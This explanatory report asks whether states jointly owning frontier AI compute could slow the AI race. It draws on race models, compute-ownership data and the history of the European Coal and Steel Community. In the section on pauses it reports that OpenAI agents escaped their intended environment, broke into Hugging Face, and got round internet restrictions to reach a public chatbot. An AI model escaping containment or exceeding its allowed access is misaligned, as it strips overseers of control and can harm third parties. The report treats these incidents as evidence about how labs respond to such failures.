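# Could joint ownership of frontier compute dampen AI race dynamics?

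## What is the AI race, and what would it mean to own compute jointly?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. Developers train the strongest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and a company or country without access to this computing power cannot compete at the top. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that states jointly own or control the machines. Europe tried something similar with heavy industry after France proposed, in the Schuman Declaration of 1950, to put French and German coal and steel under one authority and so make war between the two countries materially impossible. Whether a similar arrangement could ease the AI race depends on what the states would pool, who would join, and which competition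 they want to ease.

### Training, inference and weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean AI chips together with the software and infrastructure that run them. Frontier compute is the part that can train or run the most capable models.

An AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The main stage of training takes weeks or months. Someone who copies the resulting weights can run the model without paying to train it.

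Inference means running a finished model, which happens every time a person asks a chatbot a question. One copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but developers run so many copies that inference already used most of the world's AI compute when that paper appeared. Newer models also work through intermediate steps before they answer, which increases the compute needed for each question.

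Pooling saves more on training than on inference. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out that inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, while a training run costs the same however many people later use the model. Ten countries can therefore split a training run and each pay a tenth of it, but if they share inference they still need ten countries' worth of chips. The *Blueprint* projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster's hardware from $3 billion to about $21 billion. Those figures already look low. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI described a single contract under which the developer Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year to rent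 one data centre and part of another, whereas the *Blueprint* had projected a cost of $5.7 billion to buy the leading cluster outright in 2026.

### Why chips are the thing to count

A government that wants a grip on AI could try to control data, algorithms, researchers, finished models or chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the case for chips on four grounds:

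- People can find them. A large cluster fills an industrial site and draws enormous power. By the estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest known system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households.
- Whoever has possession of a chip can shut others out, if need be by unplugging it, and two users cannot have the same computing time at once.
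- Chips come in known models with known speeds, so an inspector can add them up.
- Few firms can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes.

Data and algorithms have none of these properties once they are public, because copying them costs almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Model weights are just as easy to copy, so a body that controls chips has much more power over the development of new models than over existing ones.

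Even counting compute has limits. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and an outsider who finds it still does not know what it is computing. Chips also cross borders illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit among analysts, were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Smuggling on that scale would cause a large error in any attempt to verify a treaty by adding up sales.

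### Who holds frontier compute

The *Blueprint* put about 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union as of November 2025. These figures are often quoted but are less certain than they look. The Epoch AI page behind them gives the American and Chinese shares for May 2025 and describes where known clusters are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found the same split for March 2025, in data that covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. The *Blueprint*'s own chart shows a total of under 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7, but the chip industry had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a minimum.

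A different method gives a similar result, though. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute made since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, which is the most that a pool without the United States and China could hold from today's stock. Europe's share of that is small. Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less computing power than one cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana.

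A country can host compute without owning it, and companies own most of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that governments and universities' share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% by 2025, while companies' share rose to about 80%. The companies' true share may be higher, since they publish less about their machines than governments do. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

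OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all their compute. The five developers with the most compute (these two, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

A treaty among states would have to deal with all three groups, because a government can regulate a data centre on its soil, but a company owns the chips inside and decides who rents them, and often another company decides what to train on them. The states would also have to keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a pool of existing machines would soon lose its importance.

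### The company race and the state race

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers or states to move faster, spend more or take less care because a rival might get ahead. In the simplest case, described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one company cuts its safety testing to release a product sooner, and the others cut theirs to keep up. Their relative positions end up roughly the same, but all of them test less than they would have liked.

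This pressure affects, among other things, how developers allocate compute. A developer can use its chips to serve customers, to research stronger models, or to do safety research, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that compute used for safety is unavailable for the other two. A lab that feels a competitor close behind therefore has an incentive to cut the compute it gives to safety research.

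*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simulated race where they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. It tested whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Players in a stylised game may not behave like lab directors or ministers, but the result suggests that a jointly owned compute pool should be judged partly by which labs or countries it leaves behind.

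Two races are going on, and they call for different remedies. In one, companies compete for customers, investment and talent. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats their race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which every lab would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. A government can impose the same safety rule on every company in its country, but Felstead worries that antitrust law may deter American labs from cooperating even where they want to, whether through joint safety testing, shared compute for safety work or an agreed pause, which competition authorities could see as a restriction of output.

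States compete for security and influence with no higher authority over them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard outside the sovereign state. It warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy show what governments see at stake. They argue that the countries hosting the data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it, and they want democracies to build faster together for that reason.

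A plan could easily calm the race between companies or the race between countries without calming the other, so anyone who proposes to dampen "the race" should specify which one. If twenty governments built a common data centre, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete using the chips they already own or rent. If the United States bound all its labs to a slower pace, the race between American companies would ease, but fear of China might grow.

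### Four things that joint ownership can mean

Proposals to pool compute use the words "joint" and "shared" for arrangements that have little in common in practice. Older industries have an example of each.

- Shared rules over national assets. Owners keep their plants and a common authority sets binding terms for them. In the European Coal and Steel Community the mines and mills stayed with their existing owners, under the decisions of a supranational executive, the High Authority.
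- Shared legal title. A common body owns the material and others hold and use it. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, is in law the owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear industries.
- A co-owned plant. Partners own a facility together and divide its output. Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, belongs to British, Dutch and German shareholders.
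- A shared development project. Members pay for one laboratory and share what it makes. The particle physics centre CERN is the usual model, and the multinational partnership in the *Blueprint* would be a version for AI.

Shared rules have the broadest effect on the race between companies. An authority that could cap the size of training runs, or require a minimum of safety testing, would bind every lab on its members' territory, whoever owned the chips, and it would not need to buy anything. Its effect on the race between states would depend on membership, since a rule that binds only France and Germany would not reassure the United States about China.

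Legal title to compute may well be a weaker restraint than rules on its use, though it sounds stronger. AI companies already use chips they don't own. Anthropic rents chips from Google and xAI, both of which compete with it, and OpenAI has also signed up Google as a supplier. Sharing hardware has not stopped these rivals from racing. A common body that owned every chip in Europe would change little if its members' companies could train whatever they liked on them. Its effect would depend on whether ownership came with a right to refuse a use, and an arrangement with that right would amount to shared rules with more administration.

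Co-owners of a computing facility control only what happens inside it. The European Union has one such scheme, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as pooling publicly owned supercomputers across member states and now offering them for AI training. This gives researchers and smaller firms access to machines they could not afford alone. It would ease a race between members only if they gave up building their own rival facilities, and it does not restrict private clusters.

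Members of a joint laboratory would share the weights as well as the chips, so none would need to fear another member developing advanced AI first. To everyone outside, the laboratory would be one more competitor, and possibly a strong one. The *Blueprint* openly argues that middle-sized economies should track or even surpass the frontier, because they would otherwise depend on American or Chinese systems. It also suggests that a responsible project might attract scarce researchers and so push other developers to behave better, but that pressure would come from competition for talent and would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

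Much of the case for pooling compute is therefore about catching up. Slowing the race would be a by-product, and the claim that pooling would do so needs its own argument. That argument has to specify an arrangement and its members, such as rules that bind both the United States and China, or a laboratory owned by a dozen of their allies and trading partners. It then has to show why a state or company that is racing now would slow down. It might no longer be able to get the chips it needs, it might lose less by coming second because it would share in a rival's success, or it might be able to see for itself that the rival was holding back. The four arrangements differ a great deal in which of these conditions they could create, and for whom.

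## How could shared ownership slow a race?

A developer in a race cuts corners when the extra chance of winning matters more to it than the extra risk of disaster. Joint ownership could change that calculation in several ways, and a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how much each might matter. The model describes teams competing to create the first very powerful AI, and later work on AI races still starts from it.

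### A model of the race

In the model, n teams compete. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and m equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

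A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of AI researchers, who know what money and staff they have but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then face the same choice, so they settle on the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team trim its safety by a tiny amount ε:

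- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of s·e, so the trim gains it ε·s·e/m.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which gives the paper's result:

s = m/(n·e), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, m = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, and so is the chance of disaster. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, since it wins half the time and the AI works half the time. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5. Neither will take full precautions alone, because a small cut from full safety gains it ε and loses it only ε/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each team does better by cutting safety, whatever the other does.

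A pool of compute could affect n and e. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little about m, which measures how far skill and resources, as opposed to risk-taking, decide the race, but a badly designed pool might lower m by accident. If the pool gave every member the same hardware and let them compete, their capabilities would be closer, and skimping on safety would decide the winner more often.

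### Giving the loser a share of the prize

Nobody in the model owns a stake in anyone else. The extension below adds one. It is an illustration and not a result from the paper. Let a safe victory pay W and losing to a safe winner pay L. Trimming safety by ε now gains a team ε·s(W − L)/m and costs it ε·W/n, so

s = m·W/(n(W − L)), again up to a maximum of 1.

With W = 1 and L = 1 − e, this is the original formula. Take the two rivals from before, whose safety was 0.5, and let each hold a quarter of the other's prize. The winner keeps 0.75 and the loser gets 0.25, so safety rises to 0.75/(2 × 0.5) = 0.75. If each holds a third, safety reaches 1. Safety rises because the loser now also has a stake in the winner's AI not failing, and because there is less to gain by coming first.

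The effect of cross-ownership weakens quickly as more rivals join. Five teams without cross-ownership choose a safety level of 0.2. If the winner keeps 60% of the prize and gives each of the others 10%, safety rises only to 0.24. To reach 1, the five would need to divide the prize almost equally, with about 19% for each loser. Ownership shares are therefore a much better tool for two or three large rivals than for the many parties to a broad treaty.

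Joint owners also need a share of the winner's gains, which a share in the chips doesn't provide by itself. Google collects its rent from Anthropic whether Anthropic comes first or third. A pool would need a claim on what its chips produce, such as a percentage of the revenue or a copy of the weights. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study one such claim, a promise by firms to give away part of any enormous profits from AI.

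States race for military and political advantage as well as profit, and they cannot share that advantage through dividends. If half the prize is money and the winner keeps the other half regardless of the contract, quarter shares in the money raise safety from 0.5 to only 0.58. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." An official who believes that will not change policy in exchange for a share of Chinese revenue.

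### Fewer racers

Merging teams lowers n. In the basic formula, with m and e both at 1, a drop from five teams to two raises safety from 0.2 to 0.5.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result from a richer model, in which labs choose how fast to go and the effort they put into safety is fixed. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all of them. One lab wins a commercial prize, and an earlier arrival improves its odds. The model then asks how much risk one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For a lab in a race of N, the threshold is

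N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. If all the labs had to follow one rule, the threshold would be r alone. A common delay leaves everyone's odds unchanged, and the rule-maker counts the whole risk, while a single lab counts only its own part. With Gan's numbers for three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month when they race and 0.25% under a common rule.

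| Arrangement in Gan's example | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

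Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The last column is therefore not a forecast. The comparison between rows is more useful, but it also depends on an assumption about how risk grows with the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own fixed amount of hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, although total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

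A merger helps only if it closes existing frontier projects. A joint laboratory built alongside them just adds a competitor. Control of chips could help enforce a merger, since a lab that lost access would drop out, but only if the pool controlled the chips that existing labs use. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a crowded field. OpenAI raises a political objection in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), crediting commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

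### Seeing what a rival is doing

Partners who run a data centre together can see much of each other's work. In the Armstrong model, teams that know each other's capabilities face a greater risk of disaster than teams that know nobody's, including their own. The leading team goes just fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If the top two are close, the leader takes hardly any precautions. For two teams with e = 1 and a maximum capability (m) of 1, knowing all capabilities raises the chance of disaster from a half to two thirds. At e = 0.5, it raises the chance from zero to 42%, though the chance is 56% if each team knows only its own capability.

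Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that rivals who learn they are level compete harder, while rivals who learn they are far apart may ease off. They also dropped the assumption that the best score always wins, and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to settle them. Gan's example shows the same pattern, with the chance of catastrophe among three labs falling from 75% to 49% if a head start improves a lab's odds half as strongly. A pool that lets partners watch each other's progress is therefore safer if the runner-up still gets something worth having.

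The operator of a shared data centre can see how much compute each job uses, so it could check whether rivals are keeping a promise to limit training runs, as well as how strong they are. How much such checks help depends on what the two sides want. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side would use proof that the other had slowed down as a chance to overtake it, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections.

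Several authors deny that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China instead face a trust dilemma, in which each should prefer restraint if it is confident that the other is restrained too, because a race makes war and loss of control more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If they are right, joint ownership could slow a race mainly by letting each country see the other's machines. Bessent's reason for refusing a pause, that "the Chinese won't pause", is consistent with a trust dilemma, but it would also be a convenient reason for an official who wanted to race anyway.

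Partners need to see all the large projects, including any that a member hides outside the pool, and they need to monitor speed as well as safety measures. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan calculates that if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking compute from customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%.

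Seeing into each other's AI projects matters even to states that do not cooperate. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They consider this stable only if each side can see the other's projects well, which requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Co-owners could have a right to see the projects they share, so they would not have to keep security weak for that purpose.

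### Assets that nobody can turn on a partner

The Schuman Declaration sought to rule out war, and the AI equivalent would be a pool of chips and models that no member could use against another.

In the model, enmity (e) includes fear of what a winner might do, and lowering it can greatly increase safety. With two teams and m = 1, halving e from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 1, which is more than the quarter shares achieved. Armstrong and colleagues name joint projects, shared technology and common aims as ways to reduce enmity. Their model excludes e above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

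This route is hard because it has to meet two conditions. First, the control has to hold in a crisis, when a member has the strongest reason to break it. A government can seize a data centre on its own soil regardless of who owns it, and nobody can control a set of weights once it has been copied. Partners would therefore want a technical or physical veto over particular uses, for instance a system that ran large jobs only with approval from several governments. Second, the pool has to contain most of what a member would need. If American companies kept their own chips and put a tenth as many into a common facility, the United States would have given up nothing that worried its partners.

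### Room to pause

A lab that stops training falls behind rivals that continue. In the version of the Armstrong model where everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can adopt a safety level of only 0.2 at e = 1, while one that is 0.6 ahead can adopt 0.6. A pool can allow more caution by combining its members' resources to build a longer lead, but this works only if the pool is ahead of all outsiders, and it may alarm them. A pool can also bind all the racers to stop together.

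One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. In Gan's example, when one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. If the prize were smaller or there were more labs, rivals might even speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, which gives some evidence of how much the race constrains a leading developer. Before the pauses, its agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great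 cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. It still released GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability had been one reason for the slowdown, on 3 September.

OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An agent in a training run had got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) quotes OpenAI as later saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing for shared limits that would keep cautious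 labs from being left behind.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to less than four weeks. Under Gan's contest formula, a lab level with two rivals has a 33% chance of winning the prize. Its chance falls to about 32% if it arrives a month late and about 17% if it arrives a year late. A lab therefore loses little by pausing for a few weeks, even in a fierce race, and OpenAI's pauses are consistent with that. They are weak evidence that a lab would pause for a year. They also don't show that a lab would stop for the sake of others, because both followed security failures that OpenAI needed to repair for its own protection.

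OpenAI's leaders do not seem to think they can go much further alone. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The company's 30 November proposal for common capability limits leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a lab that ignored it. A compute pool could check compliance and, if it controlled the labs' chips, penalise labs that ignored the limit. The pool would be most useful for pauses of many months, since labs already manage short ones without it.

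### When sharing speeds research up

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two competing firms whose research cuts their production costs. A fraction β of each firm's cost saving leaks to its competitor. For each unit of cost a firm's research saves, its own profit margin rises by (2 − β)/3 and its competitor's changes by (2β − 1)/3. If less than half of the saving leaks, research harms the competitor, so firms that plan their research together do less of it than firms that plan separately. They do more if over half leaks, because research then helps the competitor.

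*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) models firms that share all their findings. If each firm sets its own research budget, it leaves much of the work to the others, and technology advances less than it would without sharing. If the firms set their budgets jointly, technology advances more than under any other arrangement in the model.

A CERN-style joint AI laboratory would share its findings and have a common budget, the combination that produces the most progress. Members would also split the cost of each training run, so they could afford runs that none of them would pay for alone.

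Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about sharing. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would face the full risk that its own research added. Their average research share would then fall from 50% to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule. The conclusions differ because research raises profits and endangers nobody in Kamien and colleagues' model, whereas in Gan's the prize is fixed and labs would lose everything in a catastrophe.

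Governments that pool compute because they have fallen behind probably resemble the firms in the older models, in that they want progress and may not believe in the catastrophe. They would still be racing against labs outside the pool, and Gan's result holds only when there is no serious competitor outside and nobody keeps research private. A joint laboratory meant to go slowly would therefore need a limit on its training runs in its founding agreement, because shared costs and shared findings would both push it to go faster.

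## What did the Coal and Steel Community pool, and did it end Franco-German rivalry?

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Coal and Steel Community, which lasted from 1952 to 2002. France and Germany have not come close to war since it began, though American troops and a shared Soviet enemy also helped prevent war. That peace makes the Community an attractive precedent for pooling AI compute, but its members often ignored its rules.

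### The Ruhr problem

The Ruhr, a coal and steel district in western Germany, had supplied the German war effort in both world wars. During the Allied occupation, an International Ruhr Authority monitored and controlled its industry. But by 1949 the United States clearly intended to create a sovereign West Germany with little foreign oversight. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) explains the French proposal of 1950 as a way to keep the Ruhr's industry from returning to purely German control. France was about to lose its hold on the Ruhr anyway, so it gave up little by offering to share control.

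France also wanted the Ruhr's coal. Blast furnaces run on coke, a fuel made by baking suitable coal, and French steelmakers depended on Germany for much of it. Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning, had drawn up a modernisation plan that relied on German coal to expand French steel production. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity*, France and its neighbours feared that German steelmakers with a monopoly on Ruhr coal could squeeze out their French competitors and rebuild Germany's capacity for war.

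France and Germany had a separate dispute over the Saar, a smaller coal and steel region on the French border. France had detached it from Germany after the war and tied it to its own economy. The Community's founders left the Saar's status open. They counted its representatives among France's 18 delegates to the Community's assembly, and the French and German governments attached an exchange of letters about the territory to the treaty. The Saar joined West Germany in 1957, after its voters had rejected a plan to give it a European status.

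Monnet designed the proposal that Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced on 9 May 1950. According to CVCE's *The Monnet Plan* (1997), several plans for limited customs unions had already failed, and Monnet doubted that anyone could build a united Europe from the top down. He preferred to start with key industries. He wanted to ease tension with Germany and was also worried about the Cold War.

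Schuman invited other European countries to join the pool. He promised that a Franco-German war would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", according to the text in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*. He did not explain how, but presumably a country that had to share its coal and steel on equal terms, under an outside authority, could not quietly turn them into arms. The High Authority was supposed to modernise the steel industry and expand production rather than limit output.

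West Germany stood to gain equal treatment. According to Engelsberg Ideas, it would not break up its industrial cartels unless it regained full sovereignty and the same rules applied across Europe. Robert Bowie, an American lawyer, helped broker a deal in which France and West Germany gave up their claims to control the Ruhr.

The plan shrank during the negotiations. Alter and Steinberg describe governments with little interest in the joint industrial planning Monnet had hoped for. French producers wanted favourable access to German coal, while Belgian, Dutch and Italian firms wanted subsidies and time to adjust. The Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to keep the High Authority in check.

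### What the High Authority could do

The six governments signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, less than a year after Schuman's announcement. The full text is in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). The High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from any country. They decided by majority and could not take instructions from a government. Their decisions bound firms directly. These were their main powers:

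| Power | What the High Authority could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Levy (Articles 49 and 50) | Tax coal and steel output to pay for administration, research and help for workers who lost their jobs | At most 1% of average value, unless two thirds of the Council agreed to more |
| Investment (Article 54) | Lend to firms, guarantee their loans, demand their investment plans in advance and issue opinions on them | Opinions did not bind firms, unless a project relied on illegal subsidies, protection or discrimination |
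| Prices (Articles 60 and 61) | Make firms publish their prices, act against discrimination by nationality and set maximum prices | Minimum prices within the common market only in an actual or imminent "manifest crisis" |
| Cartels (Article 65) | Fine firms that fixed prices, restricted production or divided up markets | Had to permit some joint buying, selling and specialisation that improved efficiency |
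| Mergers (Article 66) | Approve or refuse mergers in advance and break up illegal ones | Had to approve mergers that did not threaten competition |
| Production quotas (Article 58) | Limit firms' output when demand fell | Only in a manifest crisis, and with the Council's consent |
| Allocation (Article 59) | Divide scarce coal and steel among the member states | Only in a serious shortage, and only if the Council could not agree unanimously on a division |

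In ordinary times, then, the High Authority policed a market. It could control quantities only in a glut or a shortage.

The Community's power over investment was weak for an institution meant to prevent rearmament. A Ruhr company planning a new steelworks might have to disclose the project and hear the High Authority's opinion, but it could ignore that opinion if it paid with its own money. An AI authority with the same power could ask to see a lab's plans for a training run and criticise them, but could not stop a lab that could pay for the run itself.

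Article 59 came closest to what Schuman had promised. If the governments could not agree during a serious shortage, the High Authority would divide the coal and steel among them based on each country's consumption and exports, not on where the coal and steel were produced. The German government would have had no right to reserve Ruhr coal for German mills.

The High Authority could also check what firms told it. In each country, its inspectors had the same powers as the national tax officials, and a firm that evaded its questions or knowingly gave false information risked a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover. A member country would have found it hard to hide a large expansion of its steel industry.

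Governments that disobeyed faced milder penalties. If two thirds of the Council agreed, the High Authority could withhold money it owed the offender and let other members break the common market's rules in return. If that failed, the matter went back to the Council. The treaty was to run for fifty years and contained no procedure for leaving. But every mine and furnace remained on some member's territory, and a government set on war could still have used its police or army to seize those within its borders, so calling war "materially impossible" was an exaggeration.

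The voting rules favored the two largest producers, France and West Germany. The Council's consent normally required four of the six governments, including one whose country produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and West Germany produced that much. If the vote was tied, a proposal could still pass if both supported it and the High Authority insisted on it. Together they could block any proposal that needed the Council's consent, and they needed only one other government to pass one that the High Authority insisted on.

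### Who owned the mines

Under Article 83 of the treaty, the Community "does not in any way prejudice the regime of ownership" of the firms subject to its rules, as Schuman had promised in his declaration. The High Authority could force a firm to sell assets acquired through an illegal merger, but this power was meant to protect competition and did not make the Community the owner.

The Community pooled authority over coal and steel but not ownership, so it could not have reduced rivalry by giving the loser a share of the winner's gains. If German steelmakers outcompeted French ones, the French received none of the German profits, and a levy capped at 1% was too small to compensate them. Any contribution the Community made to peace must have come through other means, such as inspection, equal access to supplies, or the say each government gained over the other's industry.

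### The Community in practice

The High Authority's strongest everyday powers were against cartels and mergers, and the Ruhr was the obvious place to use them. In the 1940s West Germany was the only member with highly concentrated ownership of heavy industry. Its government complied with individual rulings but was slow to advance their broader purpose. Alter and Steinberg report that the effort to break up German industry had loosened by 1952 and was over by 1958. Gillingham (1991), in *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945–1955*, concludes that the Community restored the European economy rather than reforming it as Monnet had wanted, and that the giant Ruhr producers still dominated the industry. France meanwhile arranged its own mergers, expecting bigger firms to be more competitive.

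The price rules worked little better. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were not complying with them. It responded by allowing prices to differ from the published lists by up to 2.5%, a tolerance that became known as the Monnet Margin. French and Italian steelmakers challenged the margin, and the Community's court struck it down. Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority was the only party that truly had to obey the treaty, because firms and governments so often took it to court. The French government kept controlling domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty. Steel cost more in some parts of France than in neighbouring countries, and probably less in other parts than it would have in a real common market.

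Governments could also be slow to comply after losing a case. Dutch coal producers challenged a German bonus for miners in 1956. The court ruled it illegal in 1961, but West Germany did not abolish it until 1964.

The Community's effect on trade is hard to detect. When the common market for coal opened in February 1953, the members formally abolished tariffs and quotas that weren't protecting anyone. Trade in coal and steel among the members did grow, and the political scientist Ernst Haas, who expected integration to spread from one industry to others, took this as evidence of a common market. William Diebold, who studied the Community up to 1958, found little sign that it had changed the pattern of trade or production. Alter and Steinberg side with Diebold. The growth in trade is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect, because it happened during a boom and the treaty had removed few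 real barriers.

National governments kept racing inside the pool, in the sense that they spent to expand their own steel industries because their neighbours were doing it. Italy won exemptions for a five-year transition and kept protecting its industry afterwards. Its steel output rose from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to 12.7 million in 1965, with subsidies and heavy state investment. France gave its steelmakers cheap loans, and West Germany used tax credits.

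The Community's hardest test came when Europe had too much coal and world prices fell. The High Authority asked the Council to recognise a manifest crisis, which would have let the Authority set production quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted its help, but West Germany, France and Italy refused, and by the middle of May 1959 their refusal was final. A tied vote could carry a proposal only if both large producers supported it, and both opposed this one. The three opponents agreed to aid for Belgium but insisted that national governments should decide how to deal with the crisis. Alter and Steinberg call the veto "in some ways" the Community's death knell. It is a discouraging precedent for a common limit on AI training, because the members that produced the most blocked output limits that the treaty allowed.

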